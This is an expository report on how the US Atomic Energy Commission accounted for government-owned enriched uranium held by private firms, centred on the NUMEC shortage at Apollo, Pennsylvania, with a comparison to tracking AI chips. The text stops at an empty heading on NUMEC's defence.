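# Nuclear material accountancy, the missing uranium at NUMEC, and the tracking of AI chips

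## Government-owned uranium in private plants, and why AI chips are compared with it

Nuclear material accountancy is the practice of working out from records how much uranium or plutonium a plant should hold, checking this against measurements and physical inventories, and explaining any difference. In the United States, the practice developed under an unusual rule that made the federal government the owner of all enriched uranium in the country from 1946 to 1964. From the mid-1950s, private companies held a growing share of this uranium in their own plants, where they turned it into reactor fuel. In 1965 one of them, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) of Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for some of the government's uranium, and the missing amount was enough to make several bombs. The case is relevant today to the problem of how a state might track the chips that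 train and run AI models.

### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ only in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which does not readily split. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235 (U-235), which splits when struck by a slow neutron, releasing energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split more atoms, and so on. This chain reaction runs at a steady rate in a reactor and lasts about a millionth of a second in a bomb.

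Enrichment raises the share of U-235 in uranium. Isotopes of one element react in almost the same way, so they are hard to separate chemically, and enrichment relies instead on their slight difference in weight. The United States did most of its enriching by gaseous diffusion. Operators pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes, and the lighter molecules, which carried U-235, got through a little faster. One pass achieved very little, so a plant repeated it thousands of times. The government's plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had 4,020 stages and drew 2,260 megawatts at full power, according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Production and Utilization*. That is roughly the output of two large power reactors.

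Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium that is at least 20 percent U-235, and the Department of Energy regards all of it as usable in weapons. Enrichment is the hardest and most expensive step in making it. Converting the enriched gas into an oxide or a metal is fairly straightforward, and licensed chemical companies did it as a routine service. Anyone who obtains HEU therefore skips the step that requires an industrial complex.

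The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of U-235 in HEU. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that this is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, and that it includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture. People often mistake it for the minimum that a bomb requires. The figure is good enough as a unit for judging whether a shortage is serious.

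### Who owned the uranium

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and made it the owner of all "fissionable material" under American jurisdiction, including any produced later. A private researcher who lawfully made some would receive compensation for it. The AEC could even let the researcher keep the material, but "no person shall have any title" to it. Private parties could therefore hold government-owned material even under this act, the strictest of the atomic energy laws.

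In practice they seldom did. The AEC owned nearly every plant able to produce the material in quantity, and the companies that ran those plants had to report to it, follow its security rules and accept frequent inspections. Outside researchers could apply for material, but never for enough to build a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's history *Highly Enriched Uranium: Striking a Balance*, until 1954 only the AEC, its contractors in government plants and the military held any, with minor exceptions. Guards, security clearances and strict internal controls protected it.

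The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened the field to private industry. It allowed the AEC to license companies to possess "special nuclear material", the new legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and to charge those companies for using it. But Congress declared government title to the material essential to the common defense and security, and required every licence to include the condition that title remain with the United States at all times.

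The 1954 Act did change one safeguard. The 1946 Act had barred any applicant from obtaining enough material for a bomb, whereas the new Act only required the AEC to distribute material on terms that forbade users to build one. This replaced a limit on amounts with a limit on use, which is much harder to check from outside. The AEC also chose not to extend the controls in its own plants to the new licensees, and relied mainly on criminal penalties and the licensees' liability to pay for losses.

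Ten years later, the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (Congress, 1964) repealed the requirement that the government own the material and allowed companies to own it under licence. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the Act, he said the requirement was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and that the government would keep the control it needed (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*). The Act left the AEC's regulatory powers intact, so the government could still regulate the material without owning it, although Congress had called ownership essential to security in 1954.

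The change came slowly. The AEC could grant new leases to reactor operators until the end of 1970, and existing leases could run until mid-1973. In 1967 very little material had yet passed into private ownership. The uranium that went missing at Apollo belonged to the government.

### Three kinds of holder

Companies held the government's uranium on three sets of terms. The fullest account of them is the *Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1967), which the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, wrote for the committee that oversaw the AEC.

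A cost-type contractor ran a plant that the government owned or controlled, and the government paid its costs. A fixed-price contractor worked in its own plant and delivered a product at an agreed price, using uranium that the AEC supplied for the job. A lessee rented uranium from the AEC for commercial work and paid a charge for as long as it kept the material.

| Holder | Plant | Who bore the cost of lost uranium | Where the accounting rules came from |
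|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-type contractor | The government's | The government | The AEC's own guides and instructions |
| Fixed-price contractor | The company's | Varied at first; in later contracts, generally the company | The individual contract |
| Lessee | The company's | The company | The licence and the lease |

The AEC had the most control over cost-type contractors. Because it paid for the plant and directed the work, it could tell the operator what to measure, what to record and when to take inventory. Its control over fixed-price contractors depended on the terms of each contract. AEC field offices and the AEC's main contractors wrote these contracts separately, and the General Accounting Office learned that their accounting provisions varied considerably. The AEC did not issue uniform terms until September 1962. These required a contractor to keep each contract's uranium physically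 separate from everything else in the plant, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Lessees had worked under a standard agreement since May 1960, but it did not require even one physical inventory a year until July 1963.

A company could be a lessee and a fixed-price contractor at once in the same building. The uranium in the two accounts might then have the same enrichment and chemical form, and once someone mixed the two, no laboratory could determine which account a given gram belonged to.

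### NUMEC

Zalman Shapiro, a chemist, founded NUMEC in 1957 with backing from Apollo Industries. He came from the Bettis Laboratory, where, according to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, he had played a key part in developing the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the USS *Nautilus*, and had worked on fuel for the Shippingport power station. NUMEC's Apollo plant converted uranium hexafluoride into oxides and carbides, and made these into fuel materials for naval and commercial reactors and for the government's nuclear rocket programme. It also recovered uranium from its own scrap and from scrap sent by others.

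NUMEC first leased uranium from the AEC in December 1957 and first received it as a contractor in August 1959. Most of its uranium over the years came under fixed-price contracts. The quantities were large for a young private firm. By the end of 1966, NUMEC had received about 21,750 kilograms of U-235, at many different enrichments, and had about 1,625 kilograms on hand, worth about $19.5 million. The oil company Atlantic Richfield bought NUMEC in April 1967 and sold it to Babcock & Wilcox in 1971. Fuel manufacture at Apollo ended in 1983, according to EECAP's *Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation-Apollo Information*.

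In the spring of 1965, as NUMEC prepared to close out a large contract, a significant amount of enriched uranium could not be found. An AEC survey that November put the plant's unexplained shortage since 1957 at 93.8 kilograms of U-235, nearly four times the IAEA's "significant quantity". Investigations under four presidents never established where the uranium had gone.

### Title, custody and accountancy

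Suppose a customer gives a goldsmith 100 grams of gold to make a set of rings. The customer still owns the gold and so has title to it. The goldsmith keeps it in the workshop and controls it, and so has custody. A month later, the customer cannot work out from title or custody how much of the gold is still there. That takes accountancy, which means weighing what came in, weighing the finished rings, the offcuts and the swept-up filings, and comparing the totals. Title gives the customer a claim to payment for any missing gold, but the customer cannot use that claim until someone has done the weighing.

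In a uranium plant, some of the material collects in pipes and filters, leaves with waste water or goes up the stack. The Department of Energy compares a plant's uranium ledger to a personal checkbook, in which careful entries of deposits and checks yield the current balance. The comparison fits the ledger, but it leaves out the difficulty of measuring the uranium, some of which has to be scraped out of pipes and analysed before anyone knows how much there is.

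Accountancy also differs from guarding, which uses fences, vaults and clearances to make material harder to remove. A material balance shows afterwards whether any is missing.

A shortage can have several causes, as the example of a hospital pharmacy shows. If a nurse drops and smashes a vial of morphine, that is a loss. If a burglar breaks in and takes a box, that is theft. If an authorised pharmacist signs out doses for invented patients and sells them, that is diversion, the deliberate removal of something from its authorised use or holder. The term also covers the burglary, but the pharmacist is the harder case because the morphine leaves with its paperwork in order. In all three cases, the shelf is short at the next stocktaking. It may also appear short because someone miscounted, even though no morphine has left the pharmacy.

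In the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, "diversion" is something a state does. Where a state has agreed to inspection of all its nuclear material, the term means removing material from peaceful activities to make explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove what the material was for. The people who investigated Apollo had a narrower question about a company, and they had to start from a shortage that was consistent with all of the pharmacy's explanations.

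### AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models by carrying out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Manufacturers usually sell the chips mounted in servers, and a large data centre links many thousands of chips. Governments treat them as strategic because a developer's computing power limits how capable a model it can train and how many copies it can run, and because the same models have civilian and military uses. Chips are also the part of AI development that a state can most easily control, because they are physical objects that cannot be copied as easily as software or data, and very few companies can make the best ones. The United States therefore restricts their export.

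AI chips are compared with enriched uranium partly because both are very hard to make and much easier to use. They also come from a small number of plants and then spread among private firms that have good commercial reasons to want them.

The comparison has limits. Chips should be easier to count, because each is a single item on which the maker can put a serial number, while HEU in a fuel plant is a powder, a liquid or a gas that workers dissolve, blend and spill. The amount that matters also differs, since 25 kilograms of U-235 may be enough for a bomb, whereas one stolen chip gives a foreign government very little. Uranium has to be moved before anyone else can use it, but a chip's holder can rent out access over the internet to an unauthorised user on another continent.

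Ownership is where the two histories differ most. Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, and governments regulate what the owners may do with them. A state might have firmer control if it owned the chips and companies only held them. The United States government owned enriched uranium on those terms for eighteen years, and for the last ten of them private companies held the government's material under licence. Its records can be used to test whether owning a strategic input lets a state know where it is.

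## How the Atomic Energy Commission kept its books

The AEC designed its accounting system for the plants it owned, then extended parts of it to private companies. According to the General Accounting Office, the AEC aimed to find which part of its own plants was losing uranium, so that someone could investigate and correct the cause. The system is easiest to follow through one delivery, a steel cylinder of highly enriched uranium hexafluoride shipped from the Portsmouth enrichment plant to a private fuel plant.

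### The transfer form

The shipper weighs the cylinder, analyses a sample and enters the results on a standard AEC form. The receiver makes its own measurements and signs the same form if it accepts the figures. The uranium then moves from the shipper's account to the receiver's.

Both parties have to establish the weight of the uranium and the weight of the U-235 in it. If someone replaced a kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium with a kilogram of natural uranium, the total weight would not change, but the U-235 account would be about 0.92 kilograms short.

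A second, independent measurement meant that the Atomic Energy Commission did not have to depend entirely on one plant's data, according to its *Report of the Advisory Panel on Safeguarding Special Nuclear Material*. Seven outside experts completed the report in March 1967 under Ralph Lumb, the director of a nuclear research centre in Buffalo.

Two laboratories rarely get exactly the same result when they measure the same material. The General Accounting Office explained that if the difference mattered, the shipper and receiver had to resolve it or take it to a referee. The AEC had a strict version of this procedure for the uranium concentrate it bought from mills. Jesse Johnson, who ran its raw materials division, described it at a 1959 AEC meeting. The AEC weighed and sampled each lot, and the seller could send someone to watch. Each side analysed its own portion of the sample, and they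 exchanged results by registered mail at the same time, so neither could adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If the results differed by more than an agreed limit, usually 0.3 percent uranium oxide, an umpire analysed the sample. The AEC planned to spend about $3.7 billion on concentrate over eight years, and Johnson pointed out that an error of half a percent would be worth $18.5 million.

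The AEC had no general limit of this kind for enriched uranium. It was still reviewing possible limits in 1967, when the Lumb panel urged it to adopt them.

Differences between competent laboratories could be very small. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966), the report of a survey at Apollo, compares NUMEC's measurements of the uranium carbide it sent to the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory with the laboratory's own. NUMEC took a scoop from each batch, which could have overstated the uranium, because larger and richer particles tend to collect at the top of a container. The laboratory instead divided each batch in half repeatedly until it had a small enough sample. Their results differed by more than 50 grams of uranium on only fourteen shipments, and the largest difference was 258 grams. The differences fell about equally in both directions and nearly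 cancelled out, leaving a net difference of 15 grams of uranium and 37 grams of U-235 over the whole series.

This was good evidence that NUMEC was not consistently overstating its deliveries. But the check on enrichment was less independent than the check on weight, because NUMEC used Portsmouth's enrichment analysis, which was more accurate than its own, and tested only whether the uranium had become diluted since.

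### Ledgers and material balance areas

When the cylinder arrives at the fuel plant, a clerk enters it in the ledger as a receipt. Workers then turn the gas into oxide powder, press the powder into shapes and collect the scrap. The original 20 or 30 kilograms are soon spread over dozens of cans.

To keep track of its uranium, a plant could divide itself into material balance areas, each with its own account. According to the General Accounting Office's summary of the AEC's manual, a plant could draw the boundaries around a process, a single step, a part of the building or a department. Whenever a can of uranium crossed a boundary, staff in the area it left recorded the quantity on an internal transfer form. The clerk used the form to subtract the uranium from that area's balance and add it to the receiving area's.

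A plant with several customers also kept an account for each job, so it had to record every gram twice, under the contract that had supplied it and under the area where it was. The plant needed the job accounts to settle who owed what to whom and the area accounts to find the material.

In 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission's survey team recommended a full set of such records to NUMEC. The company would keep a general ledger for the whole plant and a subsidiary ledger by area and by job, and would number its containers in advance. Staff would fill in a transfer form even when uranium was reassigned from one job to another without leaving the room. Managers would receive regular reports of losses in each area.

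### The material balance

At intervals, the plant takes a physical inventory. Workers empty the equipment as far as they can, then count, weigh and analyse what they find. The accountant compares the result with the books to find the material unaccounted for (MUF):

**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − known losses − closing physical inventory**

The first four terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be present. A positive MUF is a shortage, while a negative one means the plant found more uranium than the book inventory, usually due to a mistake in measurement or record-keeping.

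MUF is whatever remains after the accountant has entered everything else. The Atomic Energy Commission's survey team listed possible causes including measurement uncertainty, unrecognised process losses, bookkeeping errors, and diversion or theft.

Two terms in the equation, known losses and closing inventory, are open to abuse. Known losses are partly estimates. If a manager records 3 kilograms of U-235 in waste water when only 2 went down the drain, someone can remove the other kilogram and the account will still balance. The closing inventory is weakest where it includes scrap that nobody has measured properly. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisory panel warned that someone could take good material and assign the missing quantity to unmeasured scrap. Some plants had stored scrap for as long as ten years, so a false figure could have gone undetected for years.

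### An example with three areas

Consider an invented plant with a conversion room, where workers turn hexafluoride into oxide, a pressing room, where they shape the oxide, and a scrap room, where they recover uranium from waste. These are its accounts for June, in kilograms of U-235:

| | Conversion | Pressing | Scrap | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 12.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 33.0 |
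| Receipts | 40.0 | 41.0 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| Shipments | 40.5 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 34.0 |
| Known losses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Book inventory | 11.2 | 16.9 | 10.1 | 38.2 |
| Closing physical inventory | 11.1 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 36.1 |
| **MUF** | **0.1** | **2.1** | **−0.1** | **2.1** |

Each room's receipts and shipments include transfers from and to the other rooms. The conversion room, for instance, received 40.0 kilograms from outside and sent 38.5 to the pressing room and 2.0 to the scrap room. Transfers between rooms cancel out in the last column, which includes only what entered and left the building.

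The last column shows that the plant is missing 2.1 kilograms, and the separate accounts place almost all of the shortage in the pressing room. If that room's MUF was close to zero in April and May, and is again in July, the loss probably occurred in June. The manager can then open the ducts above the presses, weigh the June batches again and ask who worked there that month. With one account and one inventory a year, the manager would know only that about 2 kilograms had disappeared in the past year. By then, workers might have cleaned the ducts and mixed the June powder into later batches.

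Separate accounts also help distinguish a clerical error from a missing can. Suppose the conversion room sent only 36.5 kilograms to the pressing room, but a foreman wrote 38.5 on the form. The pressing room would still appear 2.1 kilograms short, but the conversion room would have a surplus of 1.9. A shortage next to a surplus of nearly the same size suggests a wrong transfer form. In the plant-wide account the two would mostly cancel out, and nobody would notice the mistake.

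Accounting by material balance area requires staff to fill in every internal form and take inventory room by room. NUMEC had material balance areas on paper, but during the Astronuclear contract it took inventory for the plant as a whole. The General Accounting Office therefore could not determine where or when the uranium had gone missing.

### What each kind of holder had to do

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required much more from some holders than from others. Its panel set out the rules as they stood early in 1967. A contractor in an AEC-owned plant had to describe its accounting procedures in a manual and get approval from the AEC's regional manager. The manager could demand a physical inventory every month and had to require one at least every twelve months. The contractor also had to detect and estimate its losses promptly, study how they happened and try to reduce them.

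A fixed-price contractor's accounting duties could come from its contract alone, because the 1954 Act did not require a licence for material that a company held for the AEC under contract. These contractors filled in transfer forms and sent the AEC periodic balance reports. NUMEC sent its reports monthly.

A lessee had to keep records of receipts, transfers and inventory, and to report its holdings periodically. NUMEC reported every six months on uranium it leased and every month on uranium it received under a contract, so identical cans of powder stored side by side could be on different reporting schedules.

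The rules on guarding also differed. Contractors who were not financially responsible for lost uranium had to protect 5 kilograms or more of U-235 in weapon-usable form with armed guards, or keep it in locked storage that was alarmed or regularly patrolled. They also had to ship it under armed escort. Licensees had no specific guarding standard, although many voluntarily applied similar measures.

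### What a survey checked

The AEC could calculate from the reports and transfer forms how much uranium each company should have. It sent a survey team to check whether the company had it.

The General Accounting Office found that the surveys existed mainly to protect the AEC's interest as owner, though they also gave some protection against diversion. Two directives, one from 1962 for leased material and one from 1963 for fixed-price contracts, required the survey teams to audit the records, review the plant's internal controls and independently test the inventory, including its U-235 content. The AEC's local offices decided most of the detailed procedures.

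At a fixed-price plant, a survey team had to determine whether the company had reported its losses accurately. The 1963 directive did not require the team to judge what had caused the losses or whether they were reasonable, so a company could satisfy that part of the survey by correctly reporting even an unusually large loss. The AEC added causes and probable causes to the surveys in April 1966.

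The Atomic Energy Commission's survey at Apollo in November 1965 was stricter than usual, because the team applied the standards for cost-type contractors. The team listed about 2,300 items in the plant, with NUMEC's own figures for their uranium content. They weighed 146 items chosen at random and sent samples from 34 of them to the AEC's laboratory in New Brunswick, New Jersey. Six of the weights were wrong for no recognised reason, which was within the limit of twelve in the sampling plan. Many individual analyses disagreed with NUMEC's figures by more than the team considered acceptable, mostly for sludges, ashes and other uneven residues, but the totals agreed well. The team accepted the inventory, in which about 99 percent of the U-235 was based on quantities that NUMEC had established.

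A sample like this is a reasonable test of whether a company's labels are generally reliable, but a poor way to find a few false ones. If someone had put the wrong material, at the right weight, into five of the 2,300 items, weighing would not have revealed it. If the team had picked the 34 items for analysis at random, it would have had only about a 7 percent chance of including any of the five.

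### Shipments that the AEC did not measure

A survey covered the uranium in the plant on the day of the visit. For uranium that had already left, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the transfer forms. It did not independently confirm the quantity in each shipment, domestic or foreign, because its system of control did not include such checks. According to the AEC's survey report, it relied on a technical review of the shipper's internal controls and on the receiver's measurements. The report acknowledged that this approach depended largely on the integrity of both parties.

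The arrangement made some sense because a shipper wants credit for every gram it sends, and a receiver that must pay for losses does not want to sign for a gram it never got. The AEC itself weighed concentrate from the mills because it was buying the material and had to settle a price. When enriched uranium passed from one company to another, the AEC owned it before and after, so it had no purchase to measure and left the measuring to the two companies.

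The safeguard fails if the shipper and receiver collude. Suppose the shipper writes 20 kilograms on the form but sends 18, and the receiver knowingly signs for 20. The shipper now has 2 kilograms in its building that are in nobody's books, and someone can take them away without creating any MUF there. The receiver's account is 2 kilograms short, which a survey might discover if the receiver is another American plant. The fraud also works in the other direction. If the shipper sends 22 kilograms under a form for 20, the receiver gains 2 undeclared kilograms and the shipper has a shortage to explain.

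Collusion was harder to detect when the receiver was abroad. AEC staff routinely checked that the documents had the proper signatures and that the quantities shipped and received matched. By the time of the survey, NUMEC had supplied enriched uranium under 28 foreign contracts. It sent France 100 kilograms of uranium in powder enriched to almost 60 percent in July 1964, and a similar consignment in June 1965. Each contained nearly 60 kilograms of U-235, more than twice the IAEA's significant quantity.

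In France, the United States relied on the inspectors of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel respected their technical competence, but concluded that the United States had no direct evidence of how they carried out inspections and could not independently judge how well the inspections worked. Within the United States, the panel found that the Commission often received notice of a shipment's arrival at a licensee's plant long after the shipment had left, and until then could not tell whether the material was missing or the paperwork was late.

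A separate AEC review concluded that if NUMEC followed its shipping controls properly, the figures on the forms should be correct unless there was collusion. In April 1966 the AEC was still studying whether its own staff should check shipments as they left.

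## Financial liability in place of inspection, and the audits at Apollo

The AEC depended on companies' own figures largely because of how it wrote its first rules for private holders of enriched uranium in 1955. It decided to charge companies for any material they lost and to let them choose how to look after it.

### The decision of 1955

The 1954 Act allowed the AEC to issue whatever rules it thought necessary to guard against loss or diversion. The regulation it approved on April 6, 1955 dealt mainly with protecting workers and the public from radiation. Licensees had to keep records of what they received, held and transferred, but the AEC set no standard for those records and did not require guards or locks. The General Accounting Office (1967) found that the AEC had considered adding such requirements but decided it could do without them. The AEC expected licensees to protect the material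 as "prudent businessmen", because the material was valuable and they would have to pay for anything they lost. It also expected criminal penalties to discourage theft.

Those penalties included up to five years in prison for unlicensed dealing in special nuclear material. For an offender who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum was twenty years, or life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. The AEC used these penalties as a reason not to regulate fuel plants' accounts. But the threat of prison deters theft only if the thief expects someone to notice, and the accounts are one of the main ways to notice.

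In 1955 the AEC said it would consider other measures if the policy proved inadequate. Yet Hollingsworth (1966), the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in February 1966 that nobody had formally reviewed the policy before then.

The policy also limited what AEC staff could demand. Since companies were supposed to use their own business judgement, the AEC gave licensees no specific criteria for good accounting. As late as January 1966, headquarters advised its field offices that a survey team at a private plant could suggest improvements, but that the company might reply that it did not have to change anything unless the team could show a loss of control or a breach of contract. Headquarters also accepted that a team might tolerate lapses in inventory control at a private plant that the AEC would not permit in its own plants, because the company was paying for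 the losses.

### What a company had to pay

Lessees paid for the uranium they lost and paid a charge for using the rest. The AEC's uniform terms for fixed-price contracts did not require a use charge, but an individual contract could include one.

The Astronuclear contract, which NUMEC signed with the Westinghouse laboratory in September 1962, made NUMEC liable for all the uranium it received. After its last delivery, NUMEC had 180 days to recover the leftover uranium from its scrap and return it in an acceptable form, or pay for it. It could keep this uranium free of charge for the first 90 days, then owed 4.75 percent a year on the value of whatever it had not returned. After 180 days, the AEC could repossess the material.

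These terms gave NUMEC a good reason to lose as little uranium as possible, but they also made it cheaper to recognise a loss late, because the company paid for losses only when a contract closed. Suppose a company loses 3 kilograms on one job but reports a loss of 1. It makes up the other 2 from the next customer's uranium and closes the first account. The second account is now 2 kilograms short before any loss on that job, and the company can keep doing this for as long as new uranium arrives. It may not even know, if it underestimates its losses and mixes scrap from different jobs.

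Seaborg (1966), the AEC's chairman, told the Joint Committee that the most probable explanation of the Apollo shortage was that NUMEC had consistently underestimated its losses over eight years and carried the difference over from completed jobs to new ones. The AEC could not establish whether NUMEC had done so knowingly. The General Accounting Office pointed out that if this explanation was right, NUMEC had in effect postponed paying for its earlier losses, although its records were too poor for anyone to calculate how much it had gained.

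### The security exemption of October 1964

Until the autumn of 1964, the AEC's security manual covered the uranium that NUMEC held under AEC contracts. The manual's rules depended on the quantity of material, its enrichment, and how much processing it would need before it could be used in a bomb. *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980) reconstructed these rules for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work.

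The rules treated pure compounds such as oxide as harder to use than metal. For a compound enriched above 80 percent, the strictest requirements began at 75 kilograms of U-235 and included an armed escort for shipments. Between 15 and 75 kilograms, the company needed only key-locked storage with an alarm or hourly patrols, and it could send the material by registered mail. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms falls within this middle group.

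On October 1, 1964, the AEC stopped applying these guarding rules to licensees that held unclassified material under contract and were financially responsible for losing it. Hollingsworth explained that the change brought contract material into line with leased material, which the AEC had treated this way since the 1950s. The AEC removed the rules rather than extend them to lessees because, under the 1955 policy, a company that would have to pay for a loss could decide how many guards it needed.

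The exemption probably made little difference at Apollo. The plant also handled classified documents and materials, and separate rules required fences and guards for those. An inspection in 1966 found that the plant still met the manual's requirements for unclassified material. Altman and colleagues acknowledged that their reconstruction relied on surviving documents and assumed that NUMEC had followed the procedures it promised, unless an inspector recorded otherwise.

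### What liability could deter

Hollingsworth valued highly enriched uranium at $12,000 per kilogram of U-235. NUMEC eventually paid roughly $13,850 per kilogram for its Astronuclear shortage, including use charges and interest. At that rate, 25 kilograms cost about $346,000, and keeping the same amount past the free period cost about $16,400 a year.

Sums like these would make a small manufacturer handle its uranium carefully and watch for thieves. A company that has to pay for stolen uranium has the same interest as the government in stopping a burglar or a dishonest employee. The policy was reasonable for carelessness and for theft from the company, which may be the cases the AEC mainly had in mind.

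Financial liability was a much weaker safeguard against a company whose own managers wanted to supply someone else. A foreign government trying to build a bomb could have reimbursed the company, since $346,000 was trivial beside the cost of an enrichment plant. The company would then have reported a processing loss and paid the AEC's bill, which would have settled the US government's claim whether the uranium was in the river or in another country.

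To deter such a buyer, the AEC would have had to set a price closer to the cost of the harm a stolen bomb might do, and no fuel company could have paid that. Even the ordinary price strained NUMEC's finances. According to the AEC's *Summary Notes of Meeting with Representatives of the Nuclear Materials Equipment Corporation* (1965), NUMEC's representatives warned that its auditors would find it very difficult to produce an acceptable financial report if the AEC sent an invoice for the missing uranium.

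AEC staff recognised the weakness in February 1966, when they briefed the commissioners on NUMEC. According to the minutes, which Mattson published, the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility". It might therefore miss a deliberate and systematic diversion by a company colluding with a foreign government.

### The surveys of 1960 to 1963

AEC staff had by then been visiting Apollo for more than five years. The New York office made the first survey in September 1960, and the official who wrote to NUMEC about it that October was "disturbed" by the results. NUMEC did not have adequate control over either its leased or its contract uranium. The office asked it to assign responsibility for each material balance area, record the inventory in each one, and improve its weighing and labelling. But NUMEC's staff had been very cooperative, so the office set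 the survey aside and promised another in the spring. The General Accounting Office later noted that the New York office had judged NUMEC by the standards for contractors in government plants without telling the company.

In May 1961 the New York office returned and was "pleased with the great improvement". It told NUMEC that the company met the AEC's requirements, and this time it named the standards it had used. It still suggested better weighing and labelling, an up-to-date procedures manual and faster recovery of uranium from waste.

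A headquarters team came to nearly the opposite conclusion a year later. Between May and August 1962 it found that NUMEC's internal controls were extremely limited and below the standard for government plants. NUMEC could not tell which part of the process was losing uranium, its ledgers were incomplete, and its records did not support the monthly reports it sent to the AEC. It had taken no physical inventory for fourteen months. It also had no figure for the uranium in its large backlog of stored residues, and could not readily match much of this material to a contract.

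The New York office objected to a draft of the headquarters report, arguing that the team should have compared NUMEC with "generally accepted business standards" instead of the standards for government plants. The General Accounting Office knew of no such business standards for special nuclear material and pointed out that the New York office had used the government standards itself in 1961.

The AEC did not give NUMEC the headquarters report. Its office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had taken over responsibility for NUMEC that summer, summarised the findings in a letter on October 26, 1962, about a month after NUMEC had signed the Astronuclear contract. The official in charge of nuclear materials at headquarters had told Oak Ridge privately that control at Apollo might have got worse since 1961. Oak Ridge was gentler in its letter to NUMEC. It suggested a general ledger, accounts for each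 job and area, control over internal transfer forms, and regular inventories, and said these changes would improve NUMEC's knowledge and control of its material.

NUMEC replied that it was introducing a complete system of internal checks. Two AEC representatives visited for one day in February 1963, and Oak Ridge then called the company's performance "very commendable".

Oak Ridge's own detailed survey that summer found many of the old problems. Oak Ridge first rejected NUMEC's inventory, then accepted it after NUMEC reweighed some items. It was reasonably satisfied with NUMEC's records of shipments in and out of the plant, but found that NUMEC had documented movements inside the plant poorly and had not corrected its books after taking inventory. Oak Ridge "strongly suggested" that NUMEC support its ledger entries with written documents and stop moving material between jobs where the contracts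 forbade mixing. In November, Oak Ridge officials told NUMEC by telephone that they were satisfied with its efforts.

### Lost records and a cancelled audit

NUMEC's employees were on strike from January 1 to February 25, 1964. During the strike, supervisors held a "clean up" campaign and threw out many production and engineering records. The AEC learned of this only in November 1965, when its survey team asked for the records to work out how much uranium each stage of the Astronuclear job had lost. The team could not match batches to dates or establish the order of processing from the records that remained. The AEC accepted that the destruction was inadvertent. It happened before anyone at the AEC had identified the Astronuclear shortage, although NUMEC would have had the same reason to discard the records whether the uranium had been lost in plant waste or taken from the plant.

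Oak Ridge examined NUMEC's scrap-recovery contracts in February 1964. It found badly labelled containers, uranium from several contracts mixed together, and two internal accounts that NUMEC had left out of its monthly reports. Under some contracts NUMEC held more uranium than its records showed, which Oak Ridge took as a sign that NUMEC was sampling some types of scrap badly. A surplus was no more reassuring than a shortage, since someone could have taken the extra uranium without leaving a gap in the accounts.

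On April 1, 1964, Oak Ridge warned NUMEC that the AEC might stop it from receiving and processing special nuclear material if the company did not improve. This was Oak Ridge's strongest threat in more than three years of criticism. NUMEC's president asked for patience, saying that the company's new accountability representative was trying to reconcile the records left by the previous one.

Oak Ridge completed another physical inventory in September. On October 15, two weeks after the security exemption took effect, it told NUMEC that the company's material unaccounted for was higher than the AEC could accept and that uranium had moved between jobs. The largest gap in Oak Ridge's working papers was under the Astronuclear contract, where the books listed about 274 kilograms of total uranium and the inventory had found about 186. That gap was provisional, because the plant had kept running during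 the count and NUMEC might still have been able to explain some of the difference.

An audit of the records should have settled the question, but Oak Ridge had already delayed it at NUMEC's request. In November, Oak Ridge postponed it for another thirty days so that another new accountability representative could learn the job. In December, the two sides agreed by telephone that too much time had passed to finish the audit properly, and Oak Ridge cancelled it. Oak Ridge planned a new audit for February or March 1965 but didn't begin until April, about six months after the AEC had seen a large shortage on paper.

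### The dispute of 1965

On June 17, 1965, Oak Ridge told NUMEC that it was satisfied with the latest physical inventory of the plant and would soon certify NUMEC's accounts as valid within reasonable limits. But the same inventory had revealed a shortage of more than 50 kilograms under the Astronuclear contract, and NUMEC would have to pay for the shortage.

NUMEC refused to accept the inventory because it left out material such as about 700 used air filters, which the company believed held a substantial amount of uranium. It proposed to record the filters' uranium content as the difference between what it had received and what it had shipped under the contract, and to correct that figure as it recovered and measured the uranium. Oak Ridge rejected the proposal, which would have removed the shortage from the books before anyone tested the filters.

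Zalman Shapiro, NUMEC's president, met three of the AEC's commissioners on August 10. He told them that the company had struggled to keep qualified accounting staff and had changed them several times. He also believed that the missing uranium was in drums of waste that NUMEC had buried. He admitted that he should have told the AEC about the drums in April, but had been too embarrassed because the company should never have buried that much uranium. Shapiro insisted that NUMEC had not meant to deceive anyone, and gave examples of its honesty, such as reporting more uranium in a customer's scrap than the customer had declared. Even if his account was entirely true, the AEC's auditors had not known about a possible location of the missing uranium for several months because he had chosen not to tell them.

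Later in August, Oak Ridge reported that NUMEC's control over its leased and contract material was inadequate. Its reasons included the excessive shortage, the unreported internal accounts, the unapproved transfers between jobs, and NUMEC's failure to provide an adequate inventory of its own after rejecting the AEC's. Most of these problems had appeared in earlier surveys.

### NUMEC's defence

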